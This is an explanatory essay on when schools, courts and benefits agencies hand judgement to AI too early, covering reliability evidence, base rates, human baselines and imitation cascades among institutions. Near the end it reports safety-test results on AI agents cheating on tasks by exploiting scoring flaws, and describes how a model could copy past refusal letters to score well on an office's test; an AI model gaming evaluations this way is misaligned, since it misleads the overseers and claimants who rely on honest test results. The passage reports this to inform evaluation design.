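# Social pressure and the premature use of AI for judgement in schools, courts and government agencies

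## Judgement tasks, delegation and what makes it premature

Schools, courts and government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to grade pupils, draft rulings and pick out benefit claims for refusal or investigation. They sometimes start before anyone has shown that the system does the work well, and pressure from peers, vendors and politicians is one suspected reason. In an invented example, a county benefits office with 6,000 disability claims waiting buys a tool that scores each claim from its file. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a low score means "probably not eligible". The vendor has shown the tool working on sample files, two neighbouring counties have already signed up, and the director has promised the council a launch in April. Nobody has tested the tool on the office's own past claims to see how often it would have been wrong. Caseworkers can overrule it, and by the summer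 they do so in about one case in fifty.

Deciding whether a claimant is too ill to work is a judgement task, meaning a decision about a person or case that requires weighing evidence rather than looking up a fact or applying a fixed rule. Because the tool's output now settles nearly every claim, the office has delegated this task, even if the procedure manual calls it something else. The delegation is premature because nobody knows the tool's reliability, which is how consistently it gives correct and fair outputs on the cases it will actually meet, or the human baseline, which is the measured performance of the people or process that the tool would replace or assist.

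### Judgement, clerical work and fixed rules

The Canadian federal government had to define what counts as judgement because its directive on automated decisions applies only to systems that replace or assist it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes a program that checks whether an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, and one that rejects under-18s where a regulation clearly sets that age limit. It includes a program that estimates the probability of fraud in a transaction, and one that sorts applications by complexity using criteria it generated. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes a similar distinction in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a business that lists in advance which payment cards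 it accepts has made the decision itself and its system only applies it, while a lettings platform that analyses someone's rental history and then blocks the lease is making a judgement about that person.

The two approaches seem to differ on rules that officials invent themselves. Suppose the benefits office programs its tool to refuse anyone who has missed two medical appointments. Under the British draft, this looks like a simple human rule that a machine carries out. The Canadian guide can cover it, because officials drew on their own experience and discretion to write the rule. The Canadian reading fits the problem better, because the legal question is whether the claimant can work, and missed appointments are weak evidence of that. An office that replaces this question with an easier one still faces a judgement task, but does it badly for many claimants at once.

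Marking in schools includes both rule-bound tasks and judgement tasks. A multiple-choice paper has an answer key, so marking it is rule-bound, although someone had to use judgement to set the pass mark. An essay has no key, so the marker has to weigh a clumsy but original argument against a fluent but empty one, and two competent markers can disagree. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for dividing work between people and AI, rates tasks on how well defined they are and how feasible it is to verify the output. Multiple-choice marking rates high on both measures and essay marking on neither. The framework restricts the use of AI when a task rates low on either measure and an error would be serious.

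Transcribing a court hearing is clerical work, even though it is difficult and a dropped "not" could ruin somebody, because there is a fact about which words the witness spoke and anyone with the recording can check it. Summarising the hearing for the judge requires judgement, because most of the hearing must be left out and choosing what to keep means deciding what bears on the ruling.

Official guidance on AI summaries varies with what the reader will do with them. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives summarising a meeting as an example of AI use that in most cases has no legal or similarly significant effect. The Canadian government exempts a summary of a news article for colleagues, but not a summary of client information that officers use to determine eligibility. *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the UK public sector, includes a near miss involving this second kind of summary.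 One participant described a social worker who had used the AI assistant Copilot to summarise an assessment, and it "called out something completely different". Nobody had asked Copilot to decide anything about care, but the participant thought the client might not have received the right care plan if the social worker had not read the result. This is a single second-hand anecdote.

### From background information to final decision

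An institution can hand over more or less of a task. The benefits tool might only supply background information, such as a timeline of the claimant's hospital visits. It might give advice ("refuse"), while the caseworker decides and writes the reasons. It might set a default, so that the refusal goes out unless a caseworker steps in. Or it might make the final decision, with no official looking at the file unless the claimant appeals. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) separates cognitive delegation, which hands over inferences, from executive delegation, which hands over choices. Producing the timeline is cognitive delegation, and making the final decision is executive. Advice is harder to classify, because a recommendation to refuse already contains a view about how much doubt the office should tolerate.

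*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats the matter as a dial:

$$u^{Exec} = \alpha\,u^{AI} + (1-\alpha)\,u^{Ref}$$

Here $u^{AI}$ is the system's recommendation, $u^{Ref}$ is that of an independently validated reference process, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the AI, between 0 and 1. If the tool proposes a weekly payment of £80 and the established assessment gives £120, an $\alpha$ of 0.25 produces £110. A yes-or-no claim has no midpoint, so an office would have to adjust the AI's influence some other way, perhaps by letting the tool settle only the clearest quarter of claims. The bigger difficulty is that the AI's actual weight in decisions can come to differ from the official $\alpha$.

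Design alone can cause some of that drift. The UK Home Office's IPIC tool ("Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases") recommends migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement action. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. It draws on documents the group obtained through freedom of information requests. In a reply quoted by the ICO, the Home Office says IPIC only makes recommendations and staff have no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Both accounts can be true, since a caseworker with a long queue could favour accepting recommendations to save work, even without a target. But Privacy International gives no acceptance figures, so its concern that officials rubber-stamp recommendations is an inference from the tool's design.

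Spanish police use VioGén to score the risk that a woman will suffer further violence from a partner or former partner. They are trained to overrule the score when the evidence points elsewhere, yet they accept it about 95% of the time, officials said in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times report. That rate alone is little evidence that officers defer too readily, since careful officers would also accept nearly every score from a nearly perfect tool. The criminologist Juan Jose Medina says in the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* that nobody has done the studies that would show how VioGén influences the police or the courts.

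An acceptance rate becomes informative once someone has measured the tool's errors separately. Let $e$ be the share of cases in which the advice is wrong, and $d$ the share in which staff depart from it. Even if every departure corrects an error, a share $e - d$ of all cases still ends wrongly. In the invented office $d$ is 2%. If the tool is wrong on 12% of claims, then at least 10% of claimants, 600 out of 6,000, get a wrong decision signed by a caseworker. The true figure would probably be higher because of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong or to miss what the system fails to flag.

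Several courts and governments have faced this problem and now consider what determined a decision as well as who signed it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA. A lender took the last step, so it was unclear whether the score counted as a decision. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court treated the score itself as the decision because of the finding that lenders draw "strongly" on the scores.

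US federal rules apply a similar idea. They class a use of AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights, safety or access to things such as jobs. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Scott Kupor (2026), director of the federal personnel office, calls the inquiry "functional, not formal". He treats an output as a principal basis, despite nominal review, when officials approve it without reviewing the underlying record themselves.

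*Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Since February 2026, the *Data Protection Act 2018* has applied the same test in full to law enforcement. The ICO would require a trained reviewer, with the authority to change the outcome, to look at each case before the decision takes effect, so spot checks would not be enough.

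The European court looked at how lenders generally use scores, Kupor looks for a documented record of independent judgement, and the ICO looks at the reviewer's powers and conduct. An office could do well on some of these tests and badly on others. For example, its caseworkers might have full authority and good training but still overrule only one claim in fifty because they get eight minutes per file.

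### What makes delegation premature

Delegation is premature when it comes before adequate evidence exists that the system does this task, in this setting, at least as well as the process it replaces. (What counts as adequate is a question of its own; the bar rises with the harm that a wrong decision can do.)

The words "this task" mean that a system's general ability does not count as evidence. *HAIF* rates every system "Unproven" on a type of task it has never performed, however capable it is at others, and lets it advance only on evidence from work at lower levels of autonomy. The framework allows an unproven system to run as a closely limited pilot if mistakes would do low or moderate damage, but restricts its use if they would have serious legal, financial or safety consequences, as with a disability claim.

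The setting includes the institution as well as the software. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) is about systems that reach public bodies without the governance, data infrastructure, oversight capacity or legal clarity to use them responsibly. A tool that worked in a county with digital medical records may fail in one that still scans faxes. Even a sound score is of limited use if nobody has time to hear the claimant who disputes it.

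An AI tool can be better than the process it would replace. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) reviews research in which delegation to AI replicated bias, invaded privacy and entrenched inequality, but it also notes that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions. If caseworkers get 20% of claims wrong and a tool gets 12% wrong, an office that waited for a perfect tool would be hurting claimants. No one in the invented office has measured either error rate.

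Whether a launch is premature depends on what the institution knew on the day of launch. An office that launches an untested tool has launched it too early, even if the tool turns out to be excellent. Suppose instead that the office had tried the tool on two years of past claims, found it better than its staff, and then saw errors climb after the eligibility rules changed. The launch was sound, but the office then failed, perhaps seriously, to monitor the tool. A caseworker who pastes files into a public chatbot against instructions has broken a rule, but the institution has delegated nothing unless supervisors know about it and let it continue.

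A reasonable bet under uncertainty is harder to distinguish from premature use, because it also begins with thin evidence. The office making such a bet knows this, so it limits the tool to claims where mistakes are easy to reverse, keeps the old assessment running as a fallback, and collects results that could lead it to change course. Waiting can also cause harm. If people wait fourteen months for a decision and some lose their homes, modest evidence can justify a small trial. Calling a project a pilot does not guarantee these safeguards, and the Government of Canada treats even a small pilot as production use once its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients.

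### Why institutions move early

Three social pressures could lead an institution to adopt AI further than its evidence supports. Concern for status leads a school or court to adopt AI because respected peers have done so and because it looks modern. Procurement incentives reward vendors for early sales, and can reward officials more for a launch than for a test. Stories about being left behind make delay look like failure. Kupor tells a version of that story in the same memo that contains the careful test for nominal review. He opens by warning agencies that they may be compromising hiring by failing to adopt AI, and later tells them not to wait for new features from his own office.

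Early adoption has credible explanations other than social pressure. An office may adopt AI early because its backlog has become intolerable, or because budget cuts have left it with too few staff to get through the files any other way. The gains may also be real. The ICO lists quicker decisions on large volumes of information, and more consistent ones, since an organisation can audit and improve the criteria that a system applies.

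Each explanation for adoption predicts different evidence. If backlogs drive it, the offices with the longest queues should adopt first, and should drop tools that fail to shorten them. If budgets drive it, purchases should follow staff cuts, and the business case should include the posts saved. If real gains drive it, somebody should have measured them. If imitation drives it, even offices with short queues and healthy budgets should adopt soon after their neighbours do. The causes will often mix, since a director with 6,000 waiting claims is easy to sell to. A backlog explains why an office wanted help, but it is not evidence that the tool helps.

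Anyone examining a real case, then, needs to find out what the institution knew at launch about the system's reliability, who wanted it launched on that date, and whether bad results could have stopped the project.

Whether a delegation was premature depends on how reliable the AI was at launch, and judging that requires evidence that existed before the launch. Later evaluations, whether by critics or vendors, mostly show what people learned afterwards. The launch date can help explain the cause. A date that follows from the end of a trial suggests that evidence determined the timing, while one that matches an election, a grant deadline or a contract milestone suggests that something else did.

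A project is a bet rather than a commitment if bad results could have stopped it. Stopping is possible only if someone has said in advance what would count as a bad result, someone has the authority to act on it, and the old process is still available. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the US Office of Management and Budget, makes part of this mandatory for federal agencies by requiring them to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is not performing at an appropriate level.

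The answers will often be incomplete. Journalists and courts also take more interest in systems that failed than in ones that worked, so a set of well-documented cases will make early adoption look worse than it is on average. The questions are easy to answer for the invented benefits office. The office knew nothing about the tool's reliability beyond the vendor's samples. The director wanted to start in April because of a promise to the council. Nobody was collecting results, so bad ones could not have led the office to stop using the tool.

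## What counts as showing that a model is reliable

Suppose the invented benefits office gives up its April launch and first tests the tool on two years of past claims. To justify a launch, the office has to show that the tool measures the right thing, makes few enough mistakes on this county's claims, and does not make those mistakes mainly on one group. The tool also has to keep working after the rules or the software change, and do at least as well as the caseworkers. A good result on one of these points does not make up for missing evidence on another.

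### Choosing what to measure

The office needs something to compare the tool's scores with. The caseworkers' past decisions are the easiest choice, since every file has one, but a caseworker may have misjudged whether the claimant can work. Social scientists treat this as a problem of validity, meaning whether a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) applies the idea to predictive tools and turns it into questions for people deciding whether to build one.

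Several well-known tools predict something other than what the institution cares about. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes ImpactPro, a product of the US health company Optum that picks patients for a programme of extra care. The programme is for people with the greatest medical need, but the model predicts healthcare costs. Someone with poor access to doctors costs less than an equally sick person with good access, so even a model that predicted costs perfectly could rank the first as healthier.

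Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool to help decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. The tool predicts whether a child will be placed in foster care, or referred several times, within two years. Officials decide on placements, and other people decide whom to refer, so the tool partly predicts how the system will treat a family.

The benefits office could better test whether the tool is reliable by having independent doctors examine a random sample of claimants without seeing the tool's scores. That would cost far more than exporting old decisions from a database.

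### Error rates on local cases

A model's accuracy in one setting is weak evidence that it will be accurate in another. In 2017 Epic, a US company that sells software to hospitals, released a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Wang and colleagues recount that hundreds of US hospitals adopted the tool before a 2021 study measured an AUC of 0.63. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that the tool had looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Epic eventually stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

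Even a correct local accuracy figure can mislead when the thing being predicted is rare. Take 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1% are fraudulent, and a model that is right 95% of the time on both fraudulent and honest claims:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,900 flags, 4,950 are false, which is 84%. The general formula for the share of flags that are correct is

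$$\text{share correct} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of claims that are fraudulent, $s$ is the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags, and $c$ is the share of honest claims that it leaves alone. The honest claimants outnumber the fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among the others. A program that never flagged anybody would be right on 99% of these claims, and so would beat the model on overall accuracy while catching no fraud.

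Whether it is tolerable for 84% of flags to be wrong depends on what a flag does. An investigator who picks claims at random finds one fraud in every hundred, while one who works through the flags finds about sixteen, which is a large improvement. That is useful if a flag leads only to a second look at the file, but if it stops the payments, 4,950 honest people lose their income. A better model would help, but at this rate of fraud it would have to be right 99% of the time on both fraudulent and honest claims before half its flags were correct, and about 99.9% of the time before nine in ten were.

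The local rate of fraud matters as much as the model. If that rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, 98% of the same model's flags would be wrong. A similar problem has occurred with the Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use to judge the risk of releasing defendants before trial. It was trained on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data, and Wang and colleagues report that the resulting thresholds led to too many people being detained.

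### Errors by group and over time

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. An error rate of 12% on 6,000 disability claims could consist of 10% on the 5,000 claimants with ordinary medical records and 22% on the 1,000 whose records are in another language. The office also has to count wrongful refusals and wrongful awards separately, because a group could have an average error rate and still receive most of the wrongful refusals.

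Equal error rates do not make a tool equally trustworthy for everyone. Suppose 1% of claims in one district and 5% in another are fraudulent, and the model correctly classifies 95% of fraudulent claims and 95% of honest ones in both. An honest claimant has the same 5% chance of being flagged in either district. But 84% of flags are wrong in the first district and 50% in the second, so an investigator who trusts flags equally in both will be unfair to people in the first. No imperfect model can equalise all these measures when the underlying fraud rates differ, so the office has to decide which measure matters most for its purpose.

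Test results also go out of date. Eligibility rules change, a recession brings in different claimants, and advisers learn which phrases raise a score. Scoring people can also create perverse incentives. One proposal for allocating donor kidneys would have ranked patients by how long they were likely to live after a transplant. Wang and colleagues point out that this would have weakened patients' incentive to look after their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant.

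Software updates raise the same difficulty more abruptly. If the vendor replaces the language model underneath the tool, the office's error rates describe a product that it no longer uses. It can protect itself by keeping a set of test claims that the vendor has never seen and running them again after every update. (How many claims it needs, and what score should count as a pass, are matters for the design of an adoption gate.)

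### The human baseline

In a fair comparison, the caseworkers and the tool assess the same claims, are judged against the same target, and refuse claims at the same rate. Otherwise, the tool could make fewer wrongful refusals just by refusing fewer people, which the caseworkers could also do.

The comparison should also include cheap alternatives. According to Wang and colleagues, well-designed formulas that a person can work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. If a ten-line checklist performs as well as the tool, the office has a good reason not to buy the tool.

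A vendor may instead report how often the model agrees with human raters. High agreement doesn't show that the model is accurate if the raters make mistakes, though it is a tempting measure where there is no answer key, as with essays. Suppose the caseworkers get 20% of claims wrong, and all make the same mistakes because they learned to distrust claims about chronic pain. A model that agrees with them on 95% of claims could be right on anywhere from 75% to 85%, depending on whether it is wrong or right where they disagree. A perfect model would agree with them on only 80% of claims, so it would score lower.

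Adding raters helps only if they make different mistakes. If three caseworkers each err on 20% of claims independently, their majority decision is wrong on about 10%. If they all err on the same claims, the majority is still wrong on 20%, and a model trained on their decisions will probably learn the same error. Wang and colleagues write that such a model inherits all the limitations of human judgement except inconsistency. In their example, experts who cannot see an early sign of disease in a medical image label the image healthy, and the model learns to do the same.

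### Missing outcomes for people who were refused

An office could check what happened to people afterwards instead of relying on raters, but it would learn this mainly about the people it accepted. For example, a judge who jails a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome.

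The outcomes of refused people cannot be reliably inferred from those of accepted people with similar files if the decision-maker saw something the files do not contain. Two defendants might have identical records, but only one arrives with an employer who vouches for him. The judge releases that one, and he returns to court. A model trained on released defendants would then rate people with this record as safe and recommend releasing the other one too.

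The benefits office lacks evidence about the claims that matter most. It might hold later medical reviews for 4,000 people whose claims it approved, and none for the 2,000 it refused. A tool tested on the approved claims has not been tested on the people most like those it will refuse. Appeals provide only some of the missing evidence, because people who appeal may have more energy, better advice or stronger cases than those who give up. The office would learn more by sending a random sample of refused claimants to an independent doctor, or by approving a small random share of borderline claims and following them up.

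### The case for using AI early

While a tool is being tested, the existing process keeps producing mistakes. With caseworkers wrong on 20% of claims and the tool wrong on 12%, deciding 6,000 claims the old way results in 480 more wrong decisions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make this complaint more generally in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as a case where protecting the status quo has become a goal in itself.

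The argument is strongest where human decisions are visibly inconsistent, and the best-known evidence comes from bail hearings in New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to use a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record to predict failure to appear in court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under state law. The algorithm combined many small decision trees, a standard method at the time and much simpler than today's language models.

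To deal with the selective labels problem, the researchers used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, although they see similar defendants. They started with people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known. The algorithm then chose which of them to jail until it reached the stricter judges' jailing rate. Its choices would have prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' decisions, while jailing the same number of people.

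A broader simulation estimated how jailed defendants would have behaved from the outcomes of similar defendants who had been released. In it, the algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to about 25% without changing the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to about 42% without increasing missed court dates. The judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, also did better than they did. This suggests that much of the judges' error was inconsistency, since such a model reproduces a judge's general policy without the day-to-day variation.

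A later study of bail in New York City reaches a similar conclusion. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

These are good reasons to doubt that human judgement is a safe default, but weaker reasons to launch an untested tool. Kleinberg and colleagues ran a simulation, so they did not observe what judges would do with the algorithm's advice, and their larger estimates depend on how they filled in the missing outcomes. But they did have five years of records and a natural experiment in how judges were assigned. An office that has only a vendor's sample files cannot rely on their result, because it does not know whether its own tool would outperform human judgement.

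### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues argue that better prediction is not enough. They criticize "predictive optimization", which they define as using machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 applications that might fit the definition, and examined eight of the most consequential. They raise seven objections, including mismatched targets, changed settings and unequal performance between groups, and find at least partial evidence for each objection in all eight applications.

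Wang and colleagues' most basic objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Earlier proponents of using machine learning in policy compared some decisions to carrying an umbrella. The umbrella has no effect on the rain, so a forecast is all you need to decide. Wang and colleagues reply that hardly any real policy problems are like this. A higher bail amount can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. A defendant who will probably miss a court date might turn up if someone sent a reminder or paid the bus fare. The New York comparison cannot show whether jail was the right response, because it only compares ways of choosing whom to jail.

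They also argue that many social outcomes are unpredictable by any method because they depend on events that have not happened yet. And they see a conflict between efficiency and the right to challenge a decision. A proper appeal needs staff who can explain and correct the result, and paying them uses up some of the savings that justified the tool.

One reply is that most of these objections apply to people too. A caseworker also relies on poor proxies, and cannot foresee a missed bus any better than a model can. So showing that a tool is flawed does not show that the office should keep its current process. But this reply works only if someone has measured how well both the tool and the caseworkers perform. Wang and colleagues want the developers and agencies that use the tools to be responsible for measuring this, which seems right, since they have data that a refused claimant lacks.

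Another reply is that eight cases chosen for their importance cannot establish that every application fails, and that some of the flaws look like design choices. Optum, for example, could have chosen to predict something closer to medical need. Wang and colleagues called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" in the abstract of a 2023 draft. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they claim more narrowly that it fails "on its own terms", meaning that it does not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise.

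The critique also leaves out much of what institutions now do with AI. Its definition excludes essay grading, because a model that learns from past marks imitates a judgement instead of predicting an event. A model that drafts a ruling also makes no forecast about the parties. These uses avoid the umbrella problem, but they depend more on human raters, and therefore on any errors the raters share.

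### How far recent capability gains settle the matter

AI systems have improved a great deal since the New York study. The bail algorithm had only a short list of facts about each defendant, while a current model can read a whole claim file, including the doctor's letters. The objection that a model can't understand a complicated case is now much weaker. A more capable model may also make fewer errors, and so raise fewer false flags.

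Even with a more capable model, an office still doesn't know what would have happened to the people it refused, or whether it has chosen the right target. Greater capability also helps less where nobody can easily check the answer. Kapoor and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, accept that AI has progressed rapidly on tasks with easily verifiable results, but see a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

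Like open-ended work, a disability assessment has no quick check to confirm the answer. But it is shorter and more tightly defined than a research project, and an office has thousands of past examples to test on. The research results are therefore a good reason to test a tool on casework, but they don't show that it will fail there.

Capable models also differ in how honestly they carry out tasks. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. In the tracker's results, averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, gives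 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Cheating of this kind could spoil the benefits office's own test. If some of the old files still contain the refusal letter, a model might copy the caseworker's decision and score well without assessing anyone. The gap between the two Gemini 4 models also shows a risk with updates, since a vendor could replace one with the other and still truthfully advertise a tool that runs on Gemini 4. Gray Swan's scenarios are not benefit claims, though, and a low rate of cheating doesn't measure accuracy, because a model that never cheated could still get one disability claim in eight wrong.

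## Status, imitation and reputation among institutions

Beyond the vendor's sample files, the only evidence the director of the invented benefits office has is that two neighbouring counties have signed up for the tool. If both counties tested it on their own claims and liked the results, the director has learned something useful. But one county may have signed up because the other had, and the other because its council wanted to look modern. In that case the director has learned almost nothing about the tool, and following the neighbours would be imitative adoption, which means taking up a practice because respected peers have done so, without evidence that it works.

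Sociologists and economists have described several mechanisms that lead institutions to imitate one another. These mechanisms differ in what the director believes about the tool, and therefore in what would change her mind.

### Adopting to look legitimate

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many practices because society regards them as the proper way to operate. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy, and with it money and support, whether or not the practice improves its work. Meyer and Rowan's examples include personnel departments, research units and data processing. They wrote that such techniques make an organisation look "appropriate, rational, and modern" and protect it from claims of negligence.

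An office that buys an AI tool to gain legitimacy has little reason to test it, because a good result would add little to the legitimacy the office already has and a bad one could reduce it. Meyer and Rowan expected such organisations to let their formal structure differ from their daily work, which they called decoupling, and to rely on good faith instead of inspection.

This ceremonial adoption can be fairly harmless. If caseworkers ignore the tool and carry on as before, the office has wasted money but has not delegated any judgement. The danger is that the office relies on the tool and keeps human oversight only for show. Caseworkers then sign what the tool suggests, even though the office's manual describes them as weighing every score.

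Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations in the same field become similar, a process they called institutional isomorphism. They trace where the pressure to conform comes from, whereas Meyer and Rowan mainly explain what an organisation gains by conforming. Some of the pressure is coercive and comes from bodies the organisation depends on, such as a government that sets an adoption target. Some is imitative, as when an office that doesn't know how to clear its queue copies one that seems to be coping. The rest is professional. Court administrators take similar training courses, attend the same conferences and move between each other's courts, so they come to share an idea of what a well-run court looks like. Repealing an adoption target would remove the coercive pressure but not the professional pressure.

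### Protecting a manager's reputation

A director also has her own career to think about, and a choice that helps it may harm the office. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) modelled managers who copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. This is wasteful for society but can be rational for a manager whose future jobs depend on seeming to be a good forecaster. In the model, able managers tend to receive similar information because it partly reflects the truth, while poor managers receive only noise, so agreeing with other managers looks like a sign of ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in a comment on the model that managers would herd even without this similarity, except in special cases.

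A calculation much cruder than the model shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose the director loses only one unit of reputation if she adopts a tool that fails, because all her neighbours made the same mistake, but four units if she alone refuses a tool that turns out well. If she thinks the tool has a 60% chance of failing, her expected loss is 0.6 from adopting and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 from refusing. She will adopt unless she is more than 80% sure that the tool will fail.

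A director who is protecting her reputation may buy a tool that she privately expects to be bad. Better evidence might not stop her, because she is worried about how people will assign blame. It would help more if her council asked for written reasons whether she bought the tool or refused it, and treated a well-argued refusal as competent work even if the tool later succeeded elsewhere.

### How an information cascade starts

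Institutions can also make the same mistake by copying each other, even when everyone involved wants the best tool. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explained how this happens through informational cascades in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. A cascade begins when a decision-maker does best to follow earlier choices, whatever her own evidence shows.

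Suppose that counties decide one after another whether to buy the same unreliable tool. Each county starts out thinking the tool is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, then runs a small test that gives the right answer 60% of the time. Each county can see whether earlier counties bought the tool, but not their test results. If the evidence is balanced, the county tosses a coin.

The first county follows its own test, so it buys with probability 0.4. If it buys, the second county can infer that the first county's test was favourable. The second county then buys if its own test is also favourable, and tosses a coin if its test is unfavourable, because the two results cancel out. It therefore buys with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. By the same reasoning, if the first county declines, the second declines with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

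| First two counties | Probability | What later counties do |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy | 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% | All buy, wrongly |
| Both decline | 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% | All decline, rightly |
| One buys, one declines | 24% | The third county starts afresh |

The surprising part is that everyone follows after only two purchases. Take a third county that has seen both neighbours buy, but whose own test came out unfavourable. Two purchases in a row have a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 if the tool is reliable and 0.28 if it is not. The odds that the tool is reliable are therefore

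$$\frac{0.48}{0.28} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 1.14$$

where the last fraction is the county's own unfavourable test. Odds of 1.14 to 1 mean a 53% chance that the tool works, so the county buys. It would also have bought after a favourable test, which means that its purchase tells the fourth county nothing. The fourth county is in the same position as the third, and so is the fiftieth.

If the first two counties split, their choices cancel out and the next pair faces the same probabilities. The long-run chance of a wrong cascade is therefore 0.28 ÷ (1 − 0.24), or 37%. For tests that are right with probability $p$, the general formula is

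$$\text{chance of a wrong cascade} = \frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

Cascades also start quickly. After ten counties, the chance that none has begun is below 0.1%.

A county that ignored its neighbours would be wrong 40% of the time, so watching dozens of them hardly helps. If 51 counties had instead pooled their test results and followed the majority result, they would have been wrong only about 7% of the time. Together, the counties have enough evidence to make a good decision, but a county can learn very little of it from what the others buy.

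The exact long-run error rate depends on the rule for ties. In a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) assume that an undecided county follows its own test, which lowers the rate to 31%. A respected leader can raise it. If the first county is known to run slightly better tests, right 62% of the time, every later county does best to copy it. They then all depend on a single test and are wrong 38% of the time.

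Real directors may do worse than the model predicts, because it assumes they know that most purchases carry no information. A director who sees ten neighbours buy the tool and treats their purchases as ten independent judgements would put the chance that it works at 98% before looking at her own test, when the correct figure is 63%. The 2021 review calls this error correlation neglect and notes that it can lead even a better-informed person to imitate others.

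The model also simplifies reality in some ways. Directors telephone each other, and they can adopt a tool gradually. If a county tried the tool on a tenth of its claims and its neighbours could see that it had gone no further, they could infer some of its doubts. An announcement that the county "is now using AI" omits how limited that use is.

### Why publishing outcomes can break a cascade

Two hundred purchases can rest on two small tests, so a little new evidence can outweigh them. If one county publishes an unfavourable test, no more accurate than everyone else's, the odds in favour of the tool fall from 1.71, where they stood after the first two purchases, to 1.14. A county whose own test is unfavourable then puts the odds at 0.76 and declines, while one with a favourable test still buys. Each county's choice again depends on its own test, so later counties can learn from it. An unfavourable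 public evaluation that is right 90% of the time would cut the odds from 1.71 to 0.19, and then even a county with a favourable test would decline. Both results would be the same if a thousand counties had already bought the tool, because purchases announced after the first two would have left the odds at 1.71.

Publishing results repeatedly helps more than publishing once. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect over 1,000 decisions, assuming that private tests are right 75% of the time. With no public information, 81% of cascades end up correct. An average of one published result over the 1,000 decisions raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

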